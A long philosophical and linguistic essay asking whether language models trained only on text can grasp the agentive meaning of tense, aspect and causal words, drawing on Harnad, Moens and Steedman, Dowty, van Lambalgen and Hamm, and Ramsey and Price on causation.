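# Can language models learn the meaning of time and action from text, or must they act?

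## The argument and the ideas it uses

"She was crossing the road" and "She crossed the road" are both about the past and can describe the same event, but only the second means that she reached the other side. The first is still true if a lorry hit her halfway, or if she changed her mind and turned back. What could a reader know of this difference without ever having crossed anything, set out to do something or had to break off?

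Linguists call the difference between "was crossing the street" and "crossed the street" a difference of aspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) distinguishes tense, which places an event in time (usually relative to the moment of speaking), from aspect, which concerns how the event unfolds, for example whether it is under way or complete. Crossing a street has a start, a stretch of activity and a result, which is being on the other side. An event of this kind can be under way without ever being completed, so Sam may have been building a house and never have built one, whereas anyone who was pushing a cart has pushed a cart. A reader could learn all this as rules about which sentences follow from which, and would then give the right answers about Sam's house. Many people feel that such a reader would still be missing something, perhaps what it is to be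 on the way to a place and not yet there.

That feeling underlies an argument about language models, the programs inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to this argument, people talk about time and action the way they do because they are agents, so a system that has only processed text misses part of what people mean.

### Learning from text and learning from action

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. In a graduate textbook on the subject, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain how. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole passage then breaks down into a product:

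P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. So a system that can assign a probability to every possible next token can score a text of any length. It can also write text by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

To train the model, developers run recorded text through it and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose the text runs "She was crossing the road when a" and the next token is "car". The penalty is 2.3 if the model gave "car" a probability of 0.1, and 0.7 if it gave 0.5. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers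 that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Interruptions presumably turn up after "was crossing" more often than after "crossed", so a model that picks up on this will predict better. Training therefore favors parameters that capture the traces aspect leaves in text. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed the underlying idea in 1957, writing that we know a word by the company it keeps.

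Text-only training is next-token prediction on recorded text. The model has no images and no body, and its predictions don't affect what comes next. For example, if the next word in the text is "car", that word comes next even if the model gave it a probability close to zero.

In interaction training, a model learns from the results of its own actions, whether in a conversation, a program, a website, a game or the physical world. The usual method is reinforcement learning. In each situation, the model takes an action that leads to a new situation and a numerical reward, and training makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that such a system produces its own data. It has to explore, because if it settles on the first thing that works, it will see only a small part of its environment.

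A language model can act without learning from its actions. When a finished model writes, its own words become part of its next input, but training is over and nothing that happens changes its parameters. The word "agent" is also used loosely. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, advises against looking for one canonical definition and treats agency as having several dimensions, each more or less developed. A modest definition is enough here: an agent selects actions in pursuit of goals, and what it encounters later depends on what it did.

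The leading models of late 2026 take images as well as words, and their developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks. Even the data for plain prediction is now mixed. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on its own model, lists public internet data, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic also tested how well the model resists attacks while it writes code and operates a computer, both of which involve acting. But the order in which prediction and control develop still matters. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts brains, which exist to control a body and predict as a byproduct, with language-model agents, which developers first optimize to predict text and only then adapt for control. Because the leading models are no longer text-only, the useful question is now how much text contributes to understanding "was crossing" and how much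 acting adds.

### What words are about

A witness to an accident might tell a police officer, "She was crossing the road." The form of the utterance is its sounds or letters, in order. Its reference is the relation between its expressions and things in the world. "She" stands for a particular woman, and "the road" for a particular road. The intended meaning is what the witness wants the officer to understand on this occasion, which might well be that the woman was already in the road when the driver came round the bend, so the driver is to blame.

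Text-only training gives a model only form. Whether reference and intended meaning can be recovered from form is an old dispute, and its best-known statement is the psychologist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more signs, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. In Harnad's first version, the learner is an adult who already speaks another language, and the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. Codebreakers do something similar using word frequencies and a fair idea of what an enemy government is likely to write about, but they can also draw on a first language and experience of the world. In the second version, the learner is trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language, which Harnad thinks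 is impossible.

Harnad drew on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The answers are so good that people outside think a native speaker wrote them. Searle concluded that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer doing the same thing would not either.

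How far does this reach language models? Harnad aimed the problem at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he regarded neural networks, the family to which language models belong, as exempt so long as they did not aspire to be such programs. The networks he had in mind learned from sensory input, though, while a text-only model gets tokens and more tokens. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, calls that pretty close to the canonical puzzle, which seems fair. A model has far more than a dictionary to go on, of course. Harnad anticipated this too, in a footnote where he says that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary did. He does not argue for it. In 1990 nobody could try it, and since then developers have, which turns his footnote into a claim that experiments can test. (The question also has a modern version,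 in which an octopus listens in on an undersea cable.)

Harnad's remedy is to connect words to perception. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes by sight can understand "zebra" from the description "striped horse" without having seen one. Only a base of elementary words needs a direct connection, and the words built from them inherit it. This is of limited help to the argument about time and action, because there is no object to point at for "-ing", and a photograph of a woman in the middle of a road does not show where she means to go. Harnad set motor skills aside, again in a footnote, remarking that they would no doubt turn out to matter as much as the senses. Anyone who wants to show that a system must *act* to understand therefore needs a further argument.

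### The argument in four premises

David Mumford, a mathematician who used to work on computer vision, raises a recent version of this worry in his post *AIs and Humans with Agency* (May 2026). He doubts that language models understand even the phrase "real world", because they have no senses and their training text describes many invented worlds alongside the actual one. He writes that answering questions about society from vast reading is different from learning one's place in it, which involves making mistakes that reading did not prepare one for. He compares this with how children develop. At four or five, they begin to remember sequences of events that happened to them, look forward to things and imagine what is not there, but elaborate planning, with sub-plans and alternatives, takes until adolescence. He proposes that an AI system in an office should likewise start as an apprentice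 and keep a record of its mistakes.

Mumford's claim that language models have not yet made decisions that affect the real world is out of date, and his own post contains a counterexample. A Claude model in charge of an office vending machine took a joke request for a tungsten cube seriously, ordered a supply of them, and ran out of money when they did not sell. The comparison with childhood is suggestive, but it doesn't extend to grammar. Children talk about what they did yesterday well before they can plan anything complicated, and Mumford never mentions tense or aspect.

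Nor has any single author put forward the full argument. It is a reconstruction from pieces in linguistics, philosophy and machine learning, and it goes like this:

1. Language encodes past and future, order and action in an agent's terms. Part of the meaning of tenses, of aspect, of words like "until" and of verbs like "try" involves goals, plans, choice or control. (Call this part agentive meaning.)
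2. Language does so because its speakers are agents.
3. Text alone does not convey these meanings, or a system that does not act cannot grasp them.
4. Interaction supplies what is missing.

If all four hold, a model with text-only training misses part of what people mean, and interaction training would provide it.

Premise 2 adds less to the argument than it appears to. If "was crossing" involves a goal, a reader who misses the goal misses part of the meaning, however English acquired the form. Nor does a language's having been made by agents settle who can learn it. Sailors presumably coined most sailing vocabulary, but plenty of people who have never been in a boat know what "capsize" means.

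Premise 4 can fail even if premise 3 is true. Perhaps a model could fill the gap by watching films, without acting. Or perhaps it would need a body with something at stake, in which case practice on websites would not be enough. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when a model deletes a file and then cannot open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete", but that this feedback arrives mostly as text and reaches the model's parameters only if developers use the episode for further training. This is a problem for the argument, because if an error message in text can teach a model what deleting is, it is unclear why a written record of somebody else's error message could not. A defender has to say that it matters who chose the action.

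### Three claims inside premise 3

Most of the trouble is in premise 3, which contains three claims, about information, grasp and felt experience, though it is worded as one or two. Writers move between them without saying so. Mumford, for example, says that models lack senses, that reading does not prepare anyone for certain mistakes, and that models have no emotions. Each of these points to a different deficiency. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense. They may have disagreed partly because "understand" can refer to any of the three.

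The claim about information is that text does not contain enough to work out what the forms mean. This could be true even for a reader who has everything else she needs. For example, an archaeologist studying tablets in an undeciphered script knows from experience what it is to cross a road or be interrupted, but if there are too few tablets, she will never find out which mark means "finished".

Grasp is the ability to use the information as someone who understands it would, by drawing the right conclusions in new cases and acting on them when action is needed. It can be missing even when the information is clearly present. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that define an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to apply it, in ways that no human who could give the definition would. A toddler who has often set out for the stairs and been picked up halfway, and who hears adults use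 both verb forms all day, may still not grasp the difference between them. So acting is not sufficient for grasp, whether or not it is necessary. Trott adds that it is unfair to demand a kind of grounding from models without first showing that human understanding depends on it.

The third claim is that a system which does not act lacks the experience of trying, being stopped and getting something done. Philosophers call such experience phenomenal consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes the usual definition, that there is something it is like to be the one having the experience. A midwife who has never been in labour still knows exactly what follows from "she was giving birth" and from "she gave birth", and what to do about it. She has the information and the grasp without the experience. Harnad made the same distinction in 1990. He argued that a system able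 to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to would have meanings of its own, but might not have captured subjective meaning. Tests of tense and aspect bear directly on information and grasp, so better scores on them cannot show that interaction training has given a model any experience of acting.

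## How tense, aspect and order words draw on plans and goals

Premise 1 is that part of the meaning of tense, aspect and order words involves goals, plans, choice or control. The obvious alternative is that these forms only place events on a timeline, as a list of dates does, without involving anyone's plans.

### The time line

The best-known version, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1947, uses three times. Speech time (S) is when the speaker is talking, event time (E) is when the event happens, and reference time (R) is the time the speaker is talking about. In the notation below, a comma means "at the same time" and a dash means "earlier than".

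| Sentence | Order of the three times |
|---|---|
| I saw John | E, R — S |
| I have seen John | E — R, S |
| I had seen John | E — R — S |
| I will have seen John | S — E — R |

Suppose the speaker saw John at noon and it is now three o'clock. The event time is noon in both "I saw John" and "I have seen John". In "I saw John" the reference time is also noon, so the speaker is talking about noon, and the listener has to be able to tell which occasion that is. In "I have seen John" the reference time is three o'clock, so the speaker is talking about the present situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the simple past sentence "Chapman breathed a sigh of relief" sounds strange without context, but "When Nixon was elected, Chapman breathed a sigh of relief" is fine, because the "when" clause supplies the missing reference time.

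So far there is no sign of a plan. But consider "Yesterday I lost my watch, but I have found it again", which is good English, and "I have lost my watch, but I have found it again", which isn't. Losing the watch comes before now in both, and finding it later contradicts neither. The trouble with the second sentence is that the watch is no longer missing, and nothing in Reichenbach's diagram is about watches being missing. (German speakers can say the equivalent of the second sentence, so this is a fact about the English perfect, the form with "have", and not about every form that grammar books call a perfect.)

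### What an event leaves behind

Steedman (2011) discusses the question "Have you met Miss Jones?" in *Computational Linguistic Approaches to Temporality*. On a time-line analysis, the question is whether a meeting with Miss Jones took place in the past. Steedman thinks it is about the consequent state, the state of affairs that results from such a meeting, which is roughly knowing Miss Jones. Someone who has completely forgotten the meeting can still truthfully answer yes. There must have been an earlier meeting, but that follows because causes come before their effects.

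Listeners need knowledge of the world to tell how long a consequent state lasts, because the grammar is the same whether it lasts for hours or years. The state of knowing Miss Jones lasts as long as both people are alive. With "Has the patient had anything to eat?", the state lasts a few hours because of how digestion works, so a nurse who says yes because the patient ate last Tuesday has misunderstood the question. With "Has the patient had a tetanus shot recently?", it lasts a few years because of how vaccines work.

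Moens and Steedman (1988) give more cases in *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference*. Someone going to fetch a cloth can say "I have spilled my coffee", but the sentence sounds wrong once the mess is gone. "Einstein has visited Princeton" sounds odd now that he is dead, but "Princeton has been visited by Einstein" is fine because the visit still has consequences for Princeton.

The perfect needs a consequence that still matters, but that consequence need not involve a goal. Digestion doesn't, and neither does the fading in "These colors have faded", an example from Steedman's lecture notes, *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, since dye and sunlight are enough to produce it. Plans do affect *which* consequence matters. An anaesthetist who asks whether the patient has eaten is worried about a full stomach. If a dietician asks because the patient has been refusing food, yesterday's dinner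 may well count. Moens and Steedman similarly find that "Has John worked in the garden?" is natural only if the gardening was part of a plan, or a job John had to finish before something else could happen. But a listener has to guess at the speaker's purpose with almost any question, including "Is there any milk?" I would treat this as part of intended meaning, so it gives premise 1 only weak support.

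### Four shapes of event

These examples rest on Moens and Steedman's division of an event into a preparatory process, a culmination and a consequent state, which together they call a nucleus. For climbing Everest, the process is the climb, the culmination is the moment of reaching the summit, and the consequent state is being at the top. Different descriptions pick out different parts of the nucleus, which neatly accounts for four classes that the philosopher Zeno Vendler set out in 1967.

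| Vendler's class | Examples | With "-ing" | Typical time phrase | Parts of the nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | know, believe | no | for years | consequent state |
| Activity | run, push a cart | yes | for an hour | preparatory process |
| Accomplishment | cross the street, draw a circle | yes | in an hour | all three |
| Achievement | reach, recognize | only with a shift in meaning | in an hour | culmination and consequent state |

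"Harry was reaching the top" shows the shift in meaning most clearly. Reaching the top takes no time, so it cannot be under way. According to Moens and Steedman, the listener first adds a preparatory process, the climb, and then removes the culmination, so Harry is climbing and may never arrive. The classes also belong to whole sentences more than to verbs. "Drink wine" is an activity, but "drink a bottle of wine" is an accomplishment. Similarly, "arrive" is usually an achievement, but "visitors arrived all night" describes an activity.

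Moens and Steedman call the dependence between the parts of a nucleus "contingency". It is looser than causation. For example, laying the foundations of a house makes it possible to build the walls but does not cause anyone to build them. They introduce contingency by saying that speakers see events as "planned, predicted, intended, or otherwise governed by agencies of one kind or another". "Predicted" fits oddly with the rest of the list, since people can predict events that nobody plans or intends, such as eclipses.

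A phrase like "in two hours" can measure the process leading up to an event. In "Laura reached the top in two hours," that process is her preparation. "In fifteen minutes, Harry accidentally spilled his coffee" is hard to make sense of because nobody prepares for an accident, which leaves the phrase with no process to measure. This is one of their examples, and it seems to favor premise 1. But the process can also be purely physical, as in "The kettle boiled in four minutes," so the time phrase doesn't need an intention.

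The linguist Manfred Krifka explained endpoints without mentioning goals at all. Any part of some wine is still wine, down to a reasonable size, whereas no proper part of a bottle of wine is a bottle of wine. Krifka calls a description P quantized if nothing it applies to is a proper part of something else it applies to:

P(x) and P(y) → y is not a proper part of x

Drinking uses up the wine bit by bit, so each part of the drinking matches a part of the wine. No proper part of drinking a bottle of wine is therefore drinking a bottle of wine, which is why the description is telic. This reasoning doesn't depend on the drinker's aims, and it also applies to a fire that burns down a barn.

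### "When" is about more than time

Moens and Steedman's best-known example is a sentence with three endings. When they built the 39th Street bridge,

- a local architect drew up the plans;
- they used the best materials;
- they solved most of their traffic problems.

The plans come before the bridge is built, the materials are used during construction, and the traffic eases afterwards. "When" means more than "at roughly the same time", because it needs some connection between the events beyond their timing. "When my car broke down, the sun set" is bizarre even if the two happened in the same minute, but "Just after my car broke down, the sun set" is fine. On Moens and Steedman's account, the "when" clause brings a whole nucleus to mind, and the listener uses what they know about bridges to place the other event somewhere in it. "When" therefore doesn't need a separate meaning for each of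 the three cases.

The connection does not carry over from one pair of events to the next. If Sue cried when John left, and her mother got upset when Sue cried, it doesn't follow that her mother got upset when John left. Purely temporal relations do carry over. Stories also depend on how events are connected. "Harry walked in, sat down, and took off his boots" moves forward in time because sitting down is the sort of thing that follows walking in. "At five o'clock, my car started and the rain stopped" does not move forward, because neither event leads to the other.

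All this counts against the bare time line, but the bridge example slightly favors an account based on plans, because people plan bridges. "When the dam burst, the valley flooded" is just as natural and involves no plan. With states, even the connection disappears, as in "When they built that bridge, I was still a young lad", which only describes what else was true at the time. Other order words, such as "until" and "before", require less of a connection than "when" does. It can rain until noon, or before lunch, without the rain having anything to do with noon or lunch.

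### The imperfective paradox

Aspect is a better place to look for goals. If "Mary was pushing a cart" is true, then "Mary pushed a cart" must also be true, but "Sam was building a house" can be true even if "Sam built a house" is false. Linguists call this contrast the "imperfective paradox".

It is a problem for theories of meaning rather than a real paradox. According to the first formal proposal, a past progressive sentence (one with "was -ing") is true if the plain sentence is true of some open interval before now. That works for the cart, but it implies that Sam must have finished the house, since otherwise there would be no interval in which Sam builds a house.

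The trap also matters for web search. Steedman quotes a judo club's web page on John Swatman, who reached a British Open final in 1980 and "was winning the contest when he was forced to withdraw through injury". A search engine that returns this page to someone asking whether Swatman won has found the right page, but the page shows that he did not win.

In 1979 the linguist David Dowty proposed looking at how things would have gone on. An inertia world is a possible world exactly like the real one up to the time in question, which then continues in the way one would expect from what had happened so far. Dowty's definition, in slightly simplified form, is:

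PROG(φ) is true at interval I in world w if and only if, in every inertia world of w, φ is true at some interval that includes I and continues after it.

Let φ be "Sam builds a house" and let I be last March. In every inertia world, the building that was going on in March leads to a finished house. The real world may diverge from those worlds in April, when Sam runs out of money, so "Sam was building a house" doesn't imply that he built one. Inferring "Mary pushed a cart" from "Mary was pushing a cart" requires the further assumption that an activity that fills an interval also fills any large enough part of it. Then Mary pushes a cart during I in the inertia worlds, and because those worlds match the real one during I, she also pushed a cart in the real world.

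Dowty's definition is elegant and doesn't mention goals, but it fails in some cases. If John is halfway across the street and a truck is a few centimetres away, moving too fast to stop, the expected continuation is that he never reaches the other side. The definition therefore makes it false that John was crossing the street when the truck hit him, even though he was. Similarly, "Rebecca was running across a minefield" can be true without implying that people who run across minefields normally reach the other side. The definition may also be circular. Steedman credits Alex Lascarides with showing that any sensible definition of inertia worlds must use the progressive itself, and Müller (2006) raises the same worry in a review of *The Proper Treatment of Events*.

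Moens and Steedman's own answer is much simpler. The progressive applies to a process, so the listener drops the culmination (finishing the mile), and "Roger was running a mile, but he gave up after two laps" contains no contradiction. But this leaves open what makes it true that Roger was running a mile, rather than five miles or just two laps.

Two women step off the same kerb and walk at the same speed. The first wants to reach the far side, and the second wants to pick up a hat lying in the middle of the road and come back. A lorry hits each of them just before the middle. Only the first was crossing the road, though their movements were identical. It is hard to see what could explain the difference except what they were trying to do, and this seems to me the best evidence for premise 1 from tense and aspect.

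### A small plan for crossing a road

Michiel van Lambalgen and Fritz Hamm put planning at the center of their theory. They use the event calculus, a logic that AI researchers devised so that programs could work out the effects of actions. In their paper *Event Calculus, Nominalisation, and the Progressive*, they remarked that others had suggested using it for the progressive but that nobody seemed to have done the computations. They represent a verb with up to four parts: an activity, something that changes during the activity, a culminating event and a resulting state. Their later book, *The Proper Treatment of Events* (2005), gives each verb phrase a set of rules, called a scenario, that connects these parts.

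Here is a scenario for a woman crossing a ten-metre road at 1.25 metres per second. It follows the Stanford Encyclopedia's pattern for "run a mile", with the names and numbers changed.

1. At first she is 0 metres across.
2. The event *start* makes the activity *crossing* hold.
3. *Start* also frees her distance to change. (By default everything stays as it is, so without this rule she would stay at the kerb for ever.)
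4. As long as *crossing* holds, her distance grows by 1.25 metres every second.
5. If *crossing* holds and her distance is 10 metres, the event *finish* happens.
6. *Finish* ends *crossing* and leaves her on the other side.

A listener who hears "She was crossing the road" has to make *crossing* hold at some time before now. Only *start* can bring this about, so the listener adds a *start* to their picture of what happened, say at second 0. The listener also assumes that nothing happens unless the description requires it. Since no lorry has been mentioned, the listener assumes there isn't one. Her distance therefore reaches 10 metres at second 8, *finish* happens, and the listener concludes that she got across. The book proves this formally over four pages.

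Now the speaker adds "when a lorry hit her". The collision, at second 4, ends *crossing* when she is 5 metres across. Rule 4 no longer applies, so her distance never reaches 10 and *finish* never happens. The listener has to withdraw the conclusion that she got across, but not the claim that she was crossing from second 0 to second 4. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new information can undo an earlier conclusion. "She was running" doesn't lead to a conclusion that can be undone this way, because the scenario for plain running has no rules about *finish*, and if running held at some past time, she ran.

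This clearly improves on Dowty's theory. Whether she was crossing depends on whether the activity was under way, not on how close the lorry was.

Van Lambalgen and Hamm see the scenario as a plan, and connect it with a broad claim that our sense of time "derives from being goal-oriented agents". In a 2007 review of the book, Blackburn found the opening chapter, which argues for this claim, rather rudimentary, and objected that later chapters treat its points as established when they have "at best, been indicated". It is also doubtful that the scenario has to be a plan, because its six rules include a speed, a width and a threshold, but nobody's intention. With different labels, the same rules describe an ice cube that starts melting, produces more and more water, and finishes melting when all the ice is gone. "The ice cube was melting when I put it back in the freezer" follows the same course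 as the example of the woman and the lorry. The linguists Bridget Copley and Heidi Harley have since developed a theory of unfinished events that applies equally to ice and pedestrians, based on forces that take effect unless another force gets in the way.

Steedman's lecture notes do put the goal into the formula: "John is reaching the other side of the street" is true if and only if John is walking in that direction with that goal. This gives the right result for the woman and the hat. But it can't be the general rule, because it would make "The river was reaching the sea when a landslide blocked it" false of every river. Perhaps speakers treat rivers as agents. Segerberg (1995), a logician who works on action, notes that people speak of the sun setting without attributing real agency to it, and calls this a harmless kind of personification. But this defence would remove most of premise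 1's content. If a river has a goal in the relevant sense, then "goal" only means the state that a process leads to, and a system could know about goals of that sort without having any.

In the human case, the goal determines which scenario applies. Once the listener knows that the woman was heading for the other side, the six rules apply without further reference to what she wanted. Knowing the goal matters more for long events than for short ones. Van Lambalgen and Hamm cite the psychologists Jeffrey Zacks and Barbara Tversky, who contrast events on different time scales. Over a few seconds, one hand grasps another and both go up and down. Over ten to thirty seconds that is a handshake, over a few hours it may be part of signing a treaty, and over a longer period it belongs to a peace process. The movements alone would be enough to identify the grasp, but not the peace process.

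### Steedman on planning and grammar

Another argument for premise 1 is based on the structure of sentences. Steedman (2004) argues in *Where Does Compositionality Come From?* that human grammar grew out of an older ability to plan actions. His example of a plan is getting out of a room with a closed door. The planner knows that pushing a closed door opens it, and that going through an open door leads outside. Pushing produces the state that going through requires, so the planner can join the two into one longer action, *push, then go through*. Mathematicians call this function composition, where the output of one operation becomes the input of the next.

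The planner also needs to represent the door in terms of its affordances, the things one can do with it. Steedman treats the door as a function from actions to results, so that *push* gives one result and *go through* another. This is type-raising, which turns an object into a function over the actions that can apply to it.

He finds the same two operations in grammar. In "a man who I think you like", "I think" needs a sentence after it and "you like" needs an object. Composition joins them into "I think you like", which still needs an object, as the relative clause requires. Type-raising treats the subject "you" as something that takes a verb, so it can combine with "like" before "like" has an object.

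Apes plan, but they show no sign of acquiring productive syntax. Steedman suggests that they may lack only concepts such as belief, which take a whole proposition as their content and allow one thought to contain another. He also notes that a human language area has a counterpart in the monkey brain, where some cells fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees another animal do so.

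This idea, though attractive, gives premise 1 little support. Composition is an extremely general operation. Converting a price from pounds to dollars and then adding tax is composition too, and that is no reason to think grammar comes from calculating prices. Even if Steedman is right about the history, his argument in this paper is about how people put sentences together, and two sentences with the same structure can differ completely in whether goals are part of their meaning. The lecture notes do make the claim about meaning ("We talk about plans and contingencies, rather than time as such"), but their evidence is of the kind already discussed, and most of it supports the part about contingencies rather than plans.

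### Bittner's objection and languages without tense

Bittner (2006), in *Ontology for Human Talk and Thought (not Robotics)*, objects to the whole approach. She is replying to a paper in which Hamm, van Lambalgen and Kamp compare a listener with a robot that computes a plan, carries it out and updates its model of the world. She argues that the success of the event calculus in robotics doesn't show that people think or talk in its terms, just as a robot may walk like a human without having a similar anatomy.

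She instead proposes seven basic sorts of thing, none of them plans or goals: worlds, times, places, events, states, animates and inanimates. Her evidence comes partly from Kalaallisut, the language of Greenland, and a story in a school reader. In the story, a father regularly carries his newborn son down to the shore and holds his head in a puddle, and by the time the boy can walk, he can dive for as long as an eider duck. Kalaallisut verbs have endings for mood, which separate factual reports from wishes, commands and questions. Each verb root or suffix also counts as a state, an event, a process or a habit. On her analysis, the reader can use this information to track the order of events, with much less general knowledge than the robotics approach requires.

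Some of Bittner's counterexamples are less convincing than others. Hamm, Kamp and van Lambalgen explain "Jean got a ticket. He was driving too fast" by the knowledge that getting a ticket ends the speeding. Bittner replies that the sentences can be true if Jean sped past a police camera without stopping. She treats getting the ticket as a process and the fast driving as one of its stages. That fits the camera case better, but a reader still has to know how speed cameras work. She also calls her seven sorts "presumably universal", but the analyses behind them cover four languages.

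Bittner is still right that a formalism can get the inferences right without being what speakers have in mind. This weakens the argument from van Lambalgen and Hamm's success to the claim that "was crossing" contains a plan. It doesn't affect the observations about spilled coffee and bridges, and Bittner herself cites Moens and Steedman to support her division into states, events and processes.

Tenseless languages like Kalaallisut raise a separate problem for premise 1, which mentions tenses. Mandarin is the most famous example. Its speakers use other means, such as adverbs and context, to say when things happened. Many linguists think even English has no future tense, because "will" can also express willingness, as in "He will go swimming in dangerous water". Aspect varies too. In many languages, the simpler verb form leaves open whether the event reached its end, and speakers have to add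 something to say that it did. Copley and Harley's theory was partly a response to this fact. In English, the longer form, "was crossing", leaves the ending open. So premise 1 cannot be about tense in every human language. At most, it can be about the relations between events that all languages allow people to express, with or without verb endings.

### Where goals are part of the meaning

Some English forms do require goals or plans, most clearly verbs such as "try", "manage" and "fail". Steedman's notes compare trying to do something with the progressive, since both are about the preparatory activity and can be true even if the result never comes. "Manage" adds that the result did come, and "fail" that it did not. But while "the ice was melting" is an ordinary sentence, "the ice was trying to melt" is a joke or a metaphor, because a goal is part of the meaning of "try".

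The progressive can also describe future events. On Moens and Steedman's account, "John is leaving tomorrow" means that preparations for his leaving are already in progress. They note that "Robert was working on the speech project until he got a job offer" has two readings. Either he had been doing the work, or he had only planned to do it and never started. The progressive sounds wrong for a future event that nobody controls, because it suggests that somebody has arranged it, as in "The volcano is erupting tomorrow."

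Other ways of talking about the future are less strict. Müller reports van Lambalgen and Hamm's account of why "Bill is going to throw himself off the cliff" can be appropriate even if Bill later changes his mind, while "Bill will throw himself off the cliff" can't be. On their account, both sentences involve some preparation, but "will" rules out Bill calling it off. This is plausible for Bill, but "It is going to rain" is about clouds, which prepare for rain only in a loose sense. And "The sun sets at eight tomorrow" can be true without anybody scheduling the sunset.

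So premise 1 is true of "try" and similar words, of the progressive when it refers to a planned future, and of unfinished human actions where the goal determines what the person was doing. The premise is broader than that. Elsewhere, Moens and Steedman make a strong case against the time line, but they replace it mostly with knowledge of which events lead to which. A reader needs this knowledge to understand the perfect, "when" and the difference between "was melting" and "melted". Much of it, such as knowledge about dams, dyes and digestion, involves no agent.

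## Whether agency explains why language marks past, future and cause

Perhaps the idea of one thing leading to another comes from acting. If so, the meaning of even "When the dam burst, the valley flooded", which mentions no agent, would depend partly on agency. Premise 2, that language describes time and action as it does *because* its speakers are agents, would then matter more than it seemed to. Several philosophers have held a view like this about causes.

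### The view from the middle of a decision

In *General Propositions and Causality*, written in 1929 and published in his *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931), Frank Ramsey describes a man who decides not to eat a cake because he thinks it would make him ill. Other people think it would have done him no harm. Everybody agrees that he ate no cake and was not ill. If his belief only means "either I don't eat the cake or I am ill", it is true, because he didn't eat the cake. Ramsey concluded that the two sides differ over general rules for what to expect, such as whether that sort of cake makes people ill, and he took causal laws to be rules of this kind.

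Rules for what to expect can also let us infer earlier events from later ones. We can infer a fire from smoke, but nobody thinks the smoke caused the fire. Ramsey felt that defining the cause as the earlier event missed the point. He also rejected an appeal to the Second Law of Thermodynamics, according to which disorder tends to grow. People can know that it is too late to change yesterday even if they have never learned that law, which physicists had to discover.

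He answered that the past is settled for someone deciding what to do. Price illustrates this in *The practical arrow* with the angels in Wim Wenders' film *Wings of Desire*, who watch over the people of Berlin. Suppose people who grew up there tend to choose a particular kind of doughnut. An angel who loves a trapeze artist, and doesn't know where she comes from, can sensibly hope she picks that doughnut, because it would be a sign of a Berlin childhood. But it would make no sense for the trapeze artist to pick it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up.

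The argument as a whole runs roughly as follows:

1. To an onlooker, a person's choice is evidence about what came before it as well as about what will follow.
2. While she is still deliberating, she can't use it as evidence about the past in the same way. If she chose doughnuts for the sake of having had a certain childhood, the usual link between the two would break.
3. She can use it to work out the future, because the links from her choice to later events survive however she came to choose.
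4. For her, then, the past is fixed and the future is open.
5. To call A a cause of B is to say that A would be a means to B for someone in her position.
6. So the difference between cause and effect reflects the standpoint of someone who deliberates, and causes come first because deliberation comes before action.

Price (2005) calls causal concepts "perspectival" for this reason. In *How Do Causes Depend on Us?*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael quotes his comparison of these concepts to the distinction between "us" and "them". Which people count as "them" depends on who is talking, although the people themselves are real.

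Step 5 is the hardest to accept. It comes from a 1993 paper by Peter Menzies and Price, which proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Their critic James Woodward explains the idea with a barometer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. If storms come on 30% of all days but on 80% of days when the needle is low, someone who sees a low needle should put the chance of a storm at 80%, but someone who pushes the needle down should leave it at 30%. A low needle is therefore a sign of storms but does not cause them.

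### Acting is itself causing

Menzies and Price appear to explain causing in terms of causing, because to bring something about is to cause it. They replied that nobody needs a definition of "bringing about", because from an early age people experience wanting one thing, doing another and getting what they wanted, which shows them directly what bringing about is. The title of their paper, *Causation as a Secondary Quality*, uses the philosophers' term for qualities such as color, which people also learn about from examples.

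The reply is reasonable, but it makes it hard to explain causes that nobody can bring about. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, and no one has ever moved a continental plate. Menzies and Price answered that the earthquake resembles small models whose parts seismologists *can* move. Woodward objects that small models sometimes leave out processes that matter at full size. A model is a guide to the earthquake only if the same causes operate in both, so this answer relies on the idea of cause that it was meant to explain.

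Freedom is also the wrong requirement, because a factor that someone sets freely can predict an outcome without causing it. If an experimenter measures the air pressure and freely sets the barometer needle to match, the needle will still predict storms but won't cause them. Similarly, a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because being given a pill encourages them. Taking the drug would then go with recovery, even though the drug itself did nothing.

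Woodward's own account therefore replaces the free act with an intervention, which changes one thing from outside and can affect a second thing only through the first. The exact conditions for an intervention use the notion of a cause, so they don't define causation in other terms, and Woodward doesn't claim they do. Interventions can happen without people. If a falling branch knocks the needle down and no storm follows, that is as good a test as pushing the needle down with a finger. Scientists call events of this kind natural experiments.

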